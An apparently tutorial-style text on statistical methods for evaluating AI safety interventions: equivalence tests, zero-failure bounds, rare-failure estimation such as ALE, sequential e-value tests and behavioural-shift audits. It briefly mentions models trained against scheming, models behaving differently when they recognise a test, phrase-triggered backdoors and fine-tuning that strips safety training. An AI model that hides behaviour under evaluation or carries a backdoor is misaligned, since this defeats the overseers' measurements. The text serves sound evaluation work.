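A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the change is within the margin. With a flat prior and a normal approximation, the posterior for the small test is centred on +1.0 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. About 65% of it lies between −2 and +2, 30% above +2 and 5% below −2. For the large test, the probability of a change within 2 points is 99.9%. The tail probabilities match the one-sided p-values because the prior is flat.

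An informative prior can make weak data look like strong evidence of no change. Suppose the small test's developer uses a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The probability of a change within 2 points rises from 0.65 to 0.97, but the prior alone already gave 0.95, so the 200 prompts added almost nothing. A prior centred on zero is cautious when a developer wants to claim an improvement, but it favours the claim that nothing changed. Reporting the probability before and after the data shows how much the data contributed.

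The Bayes factor for the direction of the flips works badly here. A split of 8 to 6 has a probability of 18.3% if newly refused and no longer refused prompts are equally likely, and 1/15, or 6.7%, if every possible split is equally likely. The Bayes factor is therefore 2.7 in favour of no change, and it is 3.3 for the large test's split of 16 to 12.

The two numbers are nearly the same, although the large test is far more precise. Like the McNemar test, the calculation leaves out the prompts that didn't flip, 186 in the small test and 972 in the large one. A split of 16 to 12 on a list of 200 prompts would also give 3.3, but the 90% interval would run from −2.3 to +6.3 points.

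A Bayes factor about the margin itself doesn't have this defect. It compares the hypothesis that the change is within 2 points with the hypothesis that it is larger. The developer calculates it by dividing the posterior odds of the first hypothesis by its prior odds. With a normal prior that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, the result is about 5 for the small test and about 1,900 for the large one. The values depend on the prior, but the large test provides much stronger evidence under any reasonable choice.

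### Flips in compressed models

Developers who compress language models often claim that nothing important changed. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, usually by storing its weights with fewer bits, and developers often call the loss in quality "negligible". In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used public results for individual test questions to compare compressed models with their originals. Each of the 1,707 comparisons covered one pair of models on one task, and the models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

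In the median comparison, 12.0% of answers flipped between right and wrong, but the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points because most flips in one direction cancelled flips in the other. Compression flipped more answers in the 1,398 older comparisons than in the 309 newer ones, with median flip rates of 13.7% and 4.8%. In both groups, the median flip rate was 5.2 times the median change in accuracy.

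Singh then tested every comparison for a significant difference and for equivalence within 2 points:

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100, apparently because 11 comparisons counted as both equivalent and significantly different. About 70% of all comparisons established neither a difference nor equivalence. Many of these covered a single school or university subject with at most a few hundred questions. The results are also not a random sample of compressed models, because people chose which ones to publish, and they measure correct answers rather than refusals.

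### How many prompts equivalence needs

If the true change is zero, the variance of the measured change on one prompt is simply the probability of a flip. Singh uses this to calculate the number of items that an equivalence test needs for 80% power:

n = (1.645 + z)² × flip rate / margin²,

with z = 0.84. For the median flip rate of 12.0% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 1,855 items. Treating the two runs as independent samples would have given 7,722. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement.

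However, 0.84 is too small for a test that has to reject both a rise and a fall. With 1,855 items, there is a 20% chance that the estimate is too high to reject a rise of 2 points, and another 20% chance that it is too low to reject a fall of 2 points. The test therefore succeeds only 60% of the time. To raise this to 80%, the chance of each failure must be at most 10%, which requires z = 1.28 and about 2,570 items.

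Singh explains in the appendix why the first number is 1.645 and not 1.96, but uses the same 0.84 for the second. That value is right for a one-sided test, so 1,855 items are enough for 80% power to show that accuracy did not fall by 2 points or more. The table gives both figures for four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Items by Singh's formula | Items with z = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
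| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |

An easier test can need more items than a harder one. MMLU needs almost three times as many items as GPQA because more of its answers flip, even though the original models got a median of 49% right on MMLU and 37% on GPQA.

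The correction also reverses a comparison in the paper. Singh writes that detecting a difference takes more items than showing equivalence at a margin of the same size. At the median flip rate, detecting a true 2-point change takes about 2,350 items, which is more than the original figure for equivalence (1,855) but fewer than the corrected one (2,570). The formula is only for planning, so the results of Singh's equivalence tests on the 1,707 comparisons don't depend on it.

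A developer can use the same calculation for wrongful refusals. At the small test's flip rate of 7%, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 1,500 prompts. At the large test's rate of 2.8%, it takes about 600. Both figures assume that the true change is exactly zero, which is optimistic for an intervention that retrains the model. Singh notes that the required sample size grows without limit as the true change approaches the margin. At a flip rate of 12%, it rises from 2,570 items if the true change is zero to about 7,400 if the true change is 1 point.

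### An audit of 16 published claims

Singh also audited the evidence developers offer when they claim that compression did no harm. The claims came from research papers, the documentation of published models and software vendors' technical pages. Singh started with 17 claims but removed one because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

None of the remaining 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten made the claim only in words, and the other six gave a measured result. None published the answers to individual questions for the tasks behind its claim, though three did for other tasks. An outsider therefore couldn't run a paired test of any of these claims.

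For five claims, Singh had too little information to judge whether the evaluation was large enough. For two of them, the main evidence was a chart with no readable numbers. For the other 11 claims, Singh estimated the flip rate from similar models and calculated the number of items needed for a 2-point margin. Ten of those evaluations were large enough. The other, from the paper that introduced a compression method called GPTQ, had 1,838 items but needed an estimated 2,010.

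Singh treats the GPTQ result as uncertain because a slightly lower flip rate would have made 1,838 items enough. At the lower quartile of flip rates in similar models, the formula requires only 1,364 items. With z = 1.28, it requires about 1,890 at that flip rate, so the evaluation would be too small across the whole range Singh considered. The other ten evaluations would still be large enough. But a one-sided test may be fairer, since people mostly worry that compression makes a model worse, and Singh's original figures suit that test.

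The audit also made a mistake about margins. For ten days, Singh reported that four claims had evaluations that were too small. That count treated the largest change each source had measured as the source's margin. Singh withdrew it because a developer who measures a change of 0.15 points hasn't promised to stay within 0.15 points. The count fell to one when Singh went back to the 2-point margin set before the audit.

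A large enough evaluation gives the test a good chance of succeeding, but the claim still has to pass it. Singh does not call any of the 16 claims false. The paper recommends that developers state a margin, run a paired test against it, report flips alongside the net change, compare the number of items with the number required, and publish the result for each item. These steps would work equally well for a claim that a safety intervention left the refusal rate unchanged.

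### Opposite changes on different prompts

An equivalence test on the average does not show whether behaviour changed on individual prompts. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145, some answers had still flipped. The most extreme case was a geography test with 198 questions. After compression, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, which together is about a third of the test.

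Flips cancelled out even more when Singh compared two compression methods with each other. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points on average over five runs, even though 9.1% of the problems flipped in one direction and 8.5% in the other.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average refusal rate but have very different consequences for safety. Suppose an intervention makes a model refuse 20 harmless medical questions half the time, when it used to always answer them, and always answer 20 questions about crime novels that it used to refuse half the time. If the test has 200 prompts and the model always answers the other 160, the refusal rate is 5% before and after, even though people with medical questions are worse off.

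As with the borderline prompts earlier, the developer can't distinguish such changes from noise with only one response per prompt. They would see about 10 flips in each direction, but an unchanged model that refused each prompt with 5% probability would average 9.5 each way.

Repeated responses to each prompt distinguish the two cases. With ten responses per prompt before the intervention and ten after it, refusals would rise from none to about five on each medical question and fall from about five to none on each crime question. In the unchanged model, a difference of even four refusals on one prompt would be rare. Across all 200 prompts, the standard deviation of the measured changes would be about 23 points with the intervention and about 10 points without it. Subtracting the response noise, as in the earlier estimate of V, shows that the true changes differ between prompts even though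 their average is zero.

If the developer knows in advance which groups matter, testing each one separately is simpler. When medical questions make up 5% of the list, a 30-point rise in their refusal rate adds only 1.5 points to the overall rate. A separate margin for medical questions would catch that rise, but the group would then need as many prompts as a full equivalence test.

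## Rare behaviours and zero observed failures

Some unsafe behaviours are so rare that a whole evaluation may contain none. Suppose a developer sends 2,000 different harmful prompts to a model after an intervention and collects one response to each, and the judge labels every response safe. The observed unsafe rate is zero, but the true rate could still be high enough to matter.

### The upper bound after zero failures

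If the true unsafe rate is p and the responses are independent, the probability of seeing no unsafe response among n is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 responses would contain no unsafe ones 13.5% of the time, so seeing none doesn't rule that rate out. At a rate of 0.5%, only about one in 23,000 such samples would contain none.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

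upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 2,000 responses this is 0.15%, or about one in 670.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read or report complication rates of zero, for samples of more than 30. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%.

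*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against scheming, which found no cases of one behaviour in 2,800 responses. If those responses were independent, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/2,800, or about 0.11%. Bounds that hold for several behaviours at once need a larger numerator. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version for M behaviours, ln(M/0.05)/n, which is about 6/n for 20 behaviours.

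Treating an upper bound as an estimate can reverse a comparison. Suppose 1 of 2,000 responses was unsafe before the intervention and none of 2,000 was afterwards. Someone who used the observed rate for the first run and the rule-of-three upper bound for the second would compare 0.05% with 0.15% and conclude that the unsafe rate had tripled. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this when comparing interventions.

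A posterior mean treats both runs alike, but after zero failures it depends heavily on the prior. With 2,000 clean responses, a Beta(1, 1) prior gives a mean of 0.05% and a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives 0.005%. Because supposedly neutral priors can disagree this much, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends a prior that reflects what is already known about the event.

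### From a bound to failures per million uses

A bound of 0.15% corresponds to at most 1,500 unsafe responses per million, provided several conditions hold. The margin the developer has set determines whether that rate is tolerable.

The bound applies to the million uses only if they resemble the test prompts. The developer tested harmful prompts, so if only one real request in 1,000 is of that kind, a million requests include 1,000 of them, and the bound allows 1.5 failures among those. It gives no information about the other 999,000. Even among harmful requests, the model might always fail in a language that no test prompt used. If 1% of harmful requests were in that language, the true failure rate for harmful requests would be at least 1%, however many clean responses the developer collected in other languages.

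Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Gaps in a test set can also affect forecasts that extrapolate from its highest failure scores. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, these forecasts can be too low when the test set misses a rare kind of input on which the model often fails.

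The judge also has to recognise every failure. If it catches only 80% of unsafe responses, the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.19%. The responses must be independent, which they may not be if the developer keeps pressing "regenerate" in a chat window, because a new answer in ChatGPT may depend on earlier ones (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*). The deployed configuration must be the one that was tested, and the model must not behave differently when it recognises a test.

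### When failures fall to zero

Suppose the developer also collected 2,000 responses before the intervention, and 4 of them were unsafe. A fall from 4 to 0 could still be due to chance. If the intervention did nothing, each of the four failures was equally likely to occur in either run, and all four would occur in the first run about one time in 16. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.125. With 6 failures before and none after, p is about 0.03. Five failures are too few to get p below 0.05, just as five flips are in the exact McNemar test.

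Four failures in 2,000 responses from the old version are compatible with an unsafe rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. If the rate were known to be 0.2%, an unchanged model would produce 2,000 clean responses only 1.8% of the time, but uncertainty about the old version's rate makes a clean result from the new version weaker evidence of a fall. If the developer had found 200 failures in 100,000 responses from the old version, its rate would be much more certain, and the new version's clean result would be stronger evidence. It can therefore be worth collecting more responses from the old version even after the new one has produced no failures.

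Detecting a partial improvement takes far more responses. For two separate runs with unsafe rates p and q, the earlier formula for 80% power becomes

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 responses from before the intervention and the same number from after it. The first set would contain about 47 failures and the second about 24. The table compares this sample size with the number of responses without a failure needed to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to the starting rate.

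| Starting unsafe rate | Clean responses needed for the bound | Responses on each side to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 471,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 4.7 million |

The last row is the "five-nines" standard of 99.999% reliability. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) say that tight bounds on such rare failures require a prohibitive amount of sampling.

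### Many responses to few prompts

Suppose the 2,000 clean responses were 100 responses to each of 20 prompts. The bound of 0.15% still holds for the average unsafe rate on those 20 prompts, because for any given average, a clean result is less likely when the rate varies between prompts. The bound can be far too low for other prompts of the same kind.

In the extreme case, the model always fails on some prompts and never fails on the rest. Repeats then add no information, so the developer effectively has only 20 tests, and the bound is 13.9%. That bound is valid for any pattern of failures if the prompts are a random sample, but it is usually pessimistic.

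The clustering formula gives an answer in between. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.1, the 2,000 responses are divided by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. They therefore carry about as much information as 183 independent responses, and the bound is 1.6%. Kaur considers this substitution only a rough guide and prefers a *beta-binomial* model, in which each prompt's unsafe rate is drawn from a Beta distribution. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.65%, more than four times the naive one. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a run without failures and has to take it from earlier evaluations.

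Published reports don't always make clear which unit they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that failed, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts.

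### The limit on what a clean result can show

Kaur also measures how strongly a clean result favours one unsafe rate over another. If the choice is between a rate of p and a rate half as large, the clean result is

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

times as probable under the lower rate, which is approximately e^(np/2). With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, this ratio is about 14 for p = 1%, 1.3 for p = 0.1% and 1.03 for p = 0.01%. The rarer the failure, the less a clean result shows.

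Kaur formalises this in two theorems. Let N be the largest number of independent responses a developer can collect, and F the factor by which observing no failures should shift the odds towards the lower rate, p/2. An evaluation of at most N responses can achieve this shift if and only if p is above roughly 2 × ln F / N. With 100,000 responses and a factor of two, the boundary is about 0.0014%. Comparing p with a rate of zero instead of p/2 would only halve the boundary.

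A more discriminating test can provide evidence that would otherwise take thousands of ordinary prompts. Suppose an expert attacker would succeed 90% of the time against a model with a dangerous behaviour and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attempt then favours the acceptable model by a factor of 9. At a rate of 0.1%, the same evidence would take about 4,400 clean responses to ordinary test prompts. Kaur made up these success rates for illustration, and a developer would have to measure the rate for dangerous models on a model known to have the behaviour. The whole attack counts as a single trial, even if it contains 100 prompts, because the attacker bases each prompt on the previous answers.

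### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for them, by making the failures common, measuring how often they then occur, and calculating back to the original rate. Their method, ALE, needs the model before and after fine-tuning and all the token probabilities from both versions.

Their running example is Qwen3-8B, an open model that they fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret strings securely. The model fails when its code uses an ordinary equality test, because the test's running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand responses typically contain no failures, either before or after fine-tuning.

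The first step, *amplify*, reverses the effect of the fine-tuning and continues past the original model. For every possible next token, ALE calculates

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values should make failures more common than they were in the original. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, and the one that leads to a failure had a probability of 1% before the fine-tuning and 0.1% after it. Its probability is about 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

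The second step, *locate*, chooses the value of α at which to measure. The logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a nearly straight line as α increases, then flattens as failures become very common. ALE should measure just before the line flattens. To find that point without labelling any responses, it generates a batch of typically 128 at each of many values of α and calculates how far their distribution has moved from the original model's. It converts this distance into a rough proxy for the failure rate, then selects the end of the last stretch where the proxy's logarithm rises steadily, which is α = 4.5 in the example.

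The third step, *estimate*, generates 1,024 new responses at that value and labels them. In the example, 124 were failures, a rate of 12.1%. ALE then needs the slope of the line. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of failing responses change with α. ALE can calculate that rate for each of the 124 failures from token probabilities it already has. The estimated failure rate at any other value β is

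12.1% × e^[(β − 4.5) × slope].

If the slope were 1.5, a made-up figure, the estimates would be 0.014% for the original model and 0.003% for the fine-tuned one.

### How close ALE came

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts, which sometimes took more than 100,000 responses. The lowest rates were just under one in 10,000 for complete functions and a few in 100,000 for short expressions. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. In a larger set of 49 rates, counting failures directly in 1,024 responses per rate found none for 30 of the rates. The direct counts used to check ALE are uncertain, since some contain only five failures, and ALE's accuracy for rarer failures is unknown.

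The calculation assumes the line stays straight from the amplified measurement to the target. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and ALE can estimate the curvature only at the amplified end. The effect of an error in the slope also grows with distance. From α = 4.5 to −1, an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7. In one case where most amplified responses failed, the estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the amplified responses fail, but Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after collecting the direct count for that case.

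*Importance sampling* is a check that doesn't assume a straight line. It weights each failure from the amplified model by how much less probable the same response is under the target model. The method fails if the amplified model rarely produces the kinds of failure that the target model does. In one coding task where the two models' kinds of failure didn't overlap, importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low, while ALE's estimate from the same batch was 1.3 times too high.

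In before-and-after comparisons, ALE also can't test whether there was an improvement, only estimate its size. The two versions are exactly one unit of α apart, so the estimated reduction is always e^slope. ALE gives no estimate if the slope is zero or negative, so whenever it does give one, the fine-tuned model comes out safer.

Published figures for five pairs of versions on coding tasks can be used to check ALE's estimates against direct counts. By direct count, failures became 13 to 150 times rarer, and ALE's estimates of the reduction were off by factors of 1.1 to 3.8. That is accurate enough to recognise such large improvements, but not to detect a halving of the failure rate.

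In one of these tasks, the programs behind the rarest "failures" loaded files with a safe function but failed the security test because they didn't handle one type of error. They weren't demonstrably unsafe. As real failures become rarer, the judge's mistakes can make up a larger share of the count.

Other methods also reduce the amount of sampling, and each relies on something other than direct counting:

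- Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, fit a line to failure rates measured at several levels of amplification. With the same number of labels, Reichherzer and colleagues found a typical error of 2.1 times for this approach and 1.35 for ALE.
- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, and reports matching direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.
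- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the unsafe version specifically for importance sampling. They tested events as rare as one in a billion on two small models. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller one, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 on average.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but spend more of the budget on unfinished responses that seem likely to become failures.

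Kaur's theorem covers results with no observed failures, from independent responses at the original failure rate. ALE doesn't contradict it, because ALE measures a modified model and uses its token probabilities. This takes much less sampling, but to check the straight-line assumption where failures are rare, the developer still has to count failures there.

### Provable lower bounds

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt. Their upper bound comes from ordinary sampling. Because they use a two-sided 95% interval, the zero-failure formula has 0.025 in place of 0.05, and the upper bound is about 3.7/n.

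Their lower bound comes from a search through possible responses. Each response is a path through a tree of tokens, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path. Once a partial response counts as harmful, the method treats every continuation as harmful too. The sum of the probabilities of the separate harmful branches it finds can't exceed the true probability of a harmful response, even if the search misses most of the tree. Internal signals associated with harmful text guide the search, and if they guide it poorly, the bound is lower but still valid.

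This lower bound holds with certainty, unlike the sampled upper bound, and it doesn't require the extrapolation that ALE's estimate depends on. However, it does depend on the judge, which in three of the four experiments only checked for a few listed words.

The two bounds can also be very far apart. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, and each method could generate only 1,000 tokens. At temperature 1.0, with sampling limited to the ten most probable tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The search gave a lower bound of 0.00004%, so a harmful response was certainly possible, but the upper bound on its probability was more than 100,000 times the lower bound. To show that an intervention had brought the rate below that lower bound, a developer would need about seven million clean responses to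 the same prompt.

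## Repeated looks at the data and many behaviours at once

The statistical tests so far assume that the developer fixes the number of prompts in advance, analyses the results once and studies one behaviour. In practice, people produce false alarms by checking results while the responses are still coming in, or by running both versions of a model through twenty safety tests and reporting only those whose results changed.

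### Stopping when p falls below 0.05

Suppose the developer collects responses in five equal batches, after each batch calculates a p-value from all the data so far, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. If the intervention did nothing, each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one across the five looks is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five separate experiments because the looks share data, so their false alarms tend to coincide.

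In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of a treatment with no effect. With 100 looks at the data, 37.6% of the studies reached p < 0.05 at least once. A developer who keeps collecting data and testing it indefinitely is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually, even if the intervention has no effect. Running another 100 prompts only because the first 200 gave p = 0.08 also raises the false-positive rate above 5%, though by less.

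### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical trials often have good reasons to stop early, so statisticians have worked out stricter thresholds that keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. The developer must fix the number of looks and their thresholds before starting. Two standard plans for five looks are:

| Look | Prompts so far | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
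|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The Pocock plan makes it easier to stop early but needs up to 23% more prompts than a single analysis to reach 80% power. The O'Brien–Fleming plan needs only about 3% more, because it reserves nearly all the permitted error for the end. The developer's exact McNemar p-value of 0.036 would be significant at the fifth look under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock.

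Stopping early also makes the winner's curse worse. In an O'Brien–Fleming plan with a single interim look halfway, the p-value threshold at that look is about 0.005. With 100 prompts and the variance from the developer's example, the observed fall must be at least 10.3 points to meet that threshold, however small the true fall is.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A plan limits false positives only for the looks it includes. With *e-values*, the developer can look at any time without a plan. An e-value is the money a gambler has after starting with one unit and betting against the null hypothesis in a game that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true.

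The gambler can bet on the flips from the McNemar test, since each one is a fair coin toss if the intervention changed nothing. Before each flip, the gambler stakes 40% of their current wealth, at even odds, that it will go towards safe. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.4, a loss multiplies it by 0.6, and a prompt that doesn't flip leaves it unchanged.

| Flip | Direction | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
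|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Towards safe | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Towards safe | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 3 | Towards unsafe | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| 4 | Towards safe | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| 5 | Towards safe | 1.4 | 2.30 |

Under the null hypothesis, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit whatever stopping rule they use. If a gambler who quits on reaching 20 units got there more than 5% of the time, their average final wealth would exceed one unit, which is impossible. The chance of *ever* reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. A developer can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level whenever the wealth reaches 20, however many times they have looked. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, their e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of studies.

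The developer's 20 flips towards safe and 8 towards unsafe give a final wealth of 1.4²⁰ × 0.6⁸, or about 14. That isn't enough to reject, although the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.018. The order of the flips could still have mattered. If the last flip was towards unsafe, the wealth was 23 just before it, and the developer could have stopped there and rejected.

The gambler often finishes sooner than a test with a fixed sample, but must be prepared to continue for longer. How much longer depends on the true effect and the size of the bets. Suppose 70% of flips truly go towards safe, for which a 40% stake is ideal. A one-sided exact test with a fixed sample needs about 37 flips for 80% power. The gambler has an even chance of reaching 20 by the 30th flip, but needs a little over 50 flips for an 80% chance. At the developer's flip rate of 14%, the gambler would need about 370 prompts for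 that 80% chance, compared with 265 for the fixed-sample test.

A gambler who stakes 80% of the money each time will eventually lose almost all of it, even though 70% of the flips go the right way, because each loss removes four fifths of what is left. The gambler may change the stake as results come in, but must place each bet before its flip. To detect harm as well, the developer can give half the starting money to a second gambler who bets on unsafe. With these data, that would reduce the total to about 7.

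The earlier Bayes factors of 3.0 and 5.9 for the developer's flips are also e-values. Their priors were chosen without looking at the data, so each factor equals the winnings from a particular series of fair bets. The factor of 14.2 isn't an e-value, because its prior was fitted to the results.

### An audit for behavioural shift

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of betting to compare two versions of a language model. They give both versions the same prompts and score each response from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions of scores differ by no more than a tolerance, ε.

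A small neural network chooses the bets. It learns from all previous batches of prompts to give high outputs to scores typical of the old version and low outputs to scores typical of the new one. For the next prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + output for the old version's score − output for the new version's score) / e^ε.

The bet on flips is a special case where ε = 0 and the output is 0.2 for an unsafe response and −0.2 for a safe one. A network can also bet on changes that leave the average unchanged, such as scores moving from the middle to both extremes.

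Richter and colleagues measure the distance between the two versions as the largest average difference in outputs that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most the tolerance ε, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the gambler's wealth isn't expected to grow. The test rejects when the wealth reaches 20, which is evidence that behaviour changed by more than ε. Showing that the change was smaller than ε would take an equivalence test.

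In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. They needed fewer prompts to detect the more heavily changed ones. When they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds, they found a change less than 5% of the time.

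They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity. Average toxicity rose in every case. The version trained on a mixture that included describing code and detecting stereotypes became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. For a strict test, they set ε to 0.0038, the distance that a change of sampling settings produced in the original model. The test detected a change in all five versions in every repetition, with up to 4,000 prompts each.

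At larger tolerances, detection rates fell as ε approached each version's true distance, as they should. In two settings where the estimated distance was within the tolerance, 3 of 24 tests still rejected the null hypothesis. A test with a true false positive rate of 5% would produce at least 3 rejections in 24 about 12% of the time, and the distances were only estimates, so this is weak evidence of a fault.

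For translation into Spanish and French, they set ε to 0.0072, the effect of adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompts. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Llama 3 averaged 0.17 and Aya 0.30, and nearly every test detected the difference within 100 prompts. This was an easy case because the two models are different and the gap is large.

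Both tolerances come from the effect of a change that the auditor already accepts, which is a practical way to choose a tolerance when the scale has no obvious meaning. With yes-or-no labels, the distance is the change in the unsafe rate multiplied by a constant, so a developer could choose the tolerance in percentage points instead. Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss very isolated changes, such as a *backdoor* that only a particular phrase triggers.

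### Audits that choose the next prompt

Human testers usually follow up on whatever seems to be failing, rather than working through a fixed list, and stop when they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-values to draw valid conclusions from such a search. Their audits test whether a single system meets a minimum score, not whether its behaviour has changed.

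The auditor runs two bets. The first is against the hypothesis that the system meets the minimum score on every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. Winning it is evidence of a failing group. The second is against the hypothesis that the auditor's search will have found a failing group by a set number of cases, and winning it means the system has passed this particular audit. The second bet can start only after that number of cases, because the search might still find a failing group before then.

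In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could establish it in about 15 to 25 cases, while one who had to find it first needed more. Weak auditors often passed flawed systems, so how much a pass reassures depends on how well the auditor searched.

A developer could use the same kind of search to compare a model before and after an intervention, sampling new responses from both versions for each chosen prompt. If the intervention didn't make responses to any prompt safer, betting on flips from unsafe to safe can't be profitable on average, however the developer picks the next prompt. A wealth of 20 would therefore be evidence that responses to some prompts became safer. It wouldn't be an estimate of the average change, because the developer chose prompts that seemed likely to show one.

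*CELEUS* (2026) estimates an average while choosing which responses to score. It starts with a rough prediction of each response's score, then properly scores more of the responses whose predictions seem least reliable, and corrects for having chosen those more often. Its confidence interval stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. It scored 54–62% fewer responses than competing methods to reach the same precision. The method still generates all the responses first, so it reduces only the scoring, which is most useful when experts do the judging.

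### Early stopping in a Bayesian analysis

A posterior doesn't depend on why the developer stopped collecting data, because the stopping rule depends only on data that the posterior already includes. After 20 flips towards safe and 8 towards unsafe, the uniform prior gives a 98.8% probability that flips favour safety, whether the developer planned to stop at 28 flips or stopped because the result looked good.

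Repeated checking also raises the long-run error rate of a Bayesian analysis. With a flat prior and a normal approximation, a posterior probability above 97.5% for either a fall or a rise corresponds exactly to a two-sided p-value below 0.05. A developer who checks five times and stops at that probability will therefore claim a change in about 14% of evaluations of interventions that have no effect, the same rate as a developer who stops when the p-value falls below 0.05.

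These facts are compatible because they describe different averages. If true effects followed the prior, about 97.5% of the claims made at that threshold would be correct, regardless of the number of looks. But a flat prior gives very little probability to effects near zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 interventions, 900 did nothing. About 45 of those passed a single test, and about 128 would pass with five looks.

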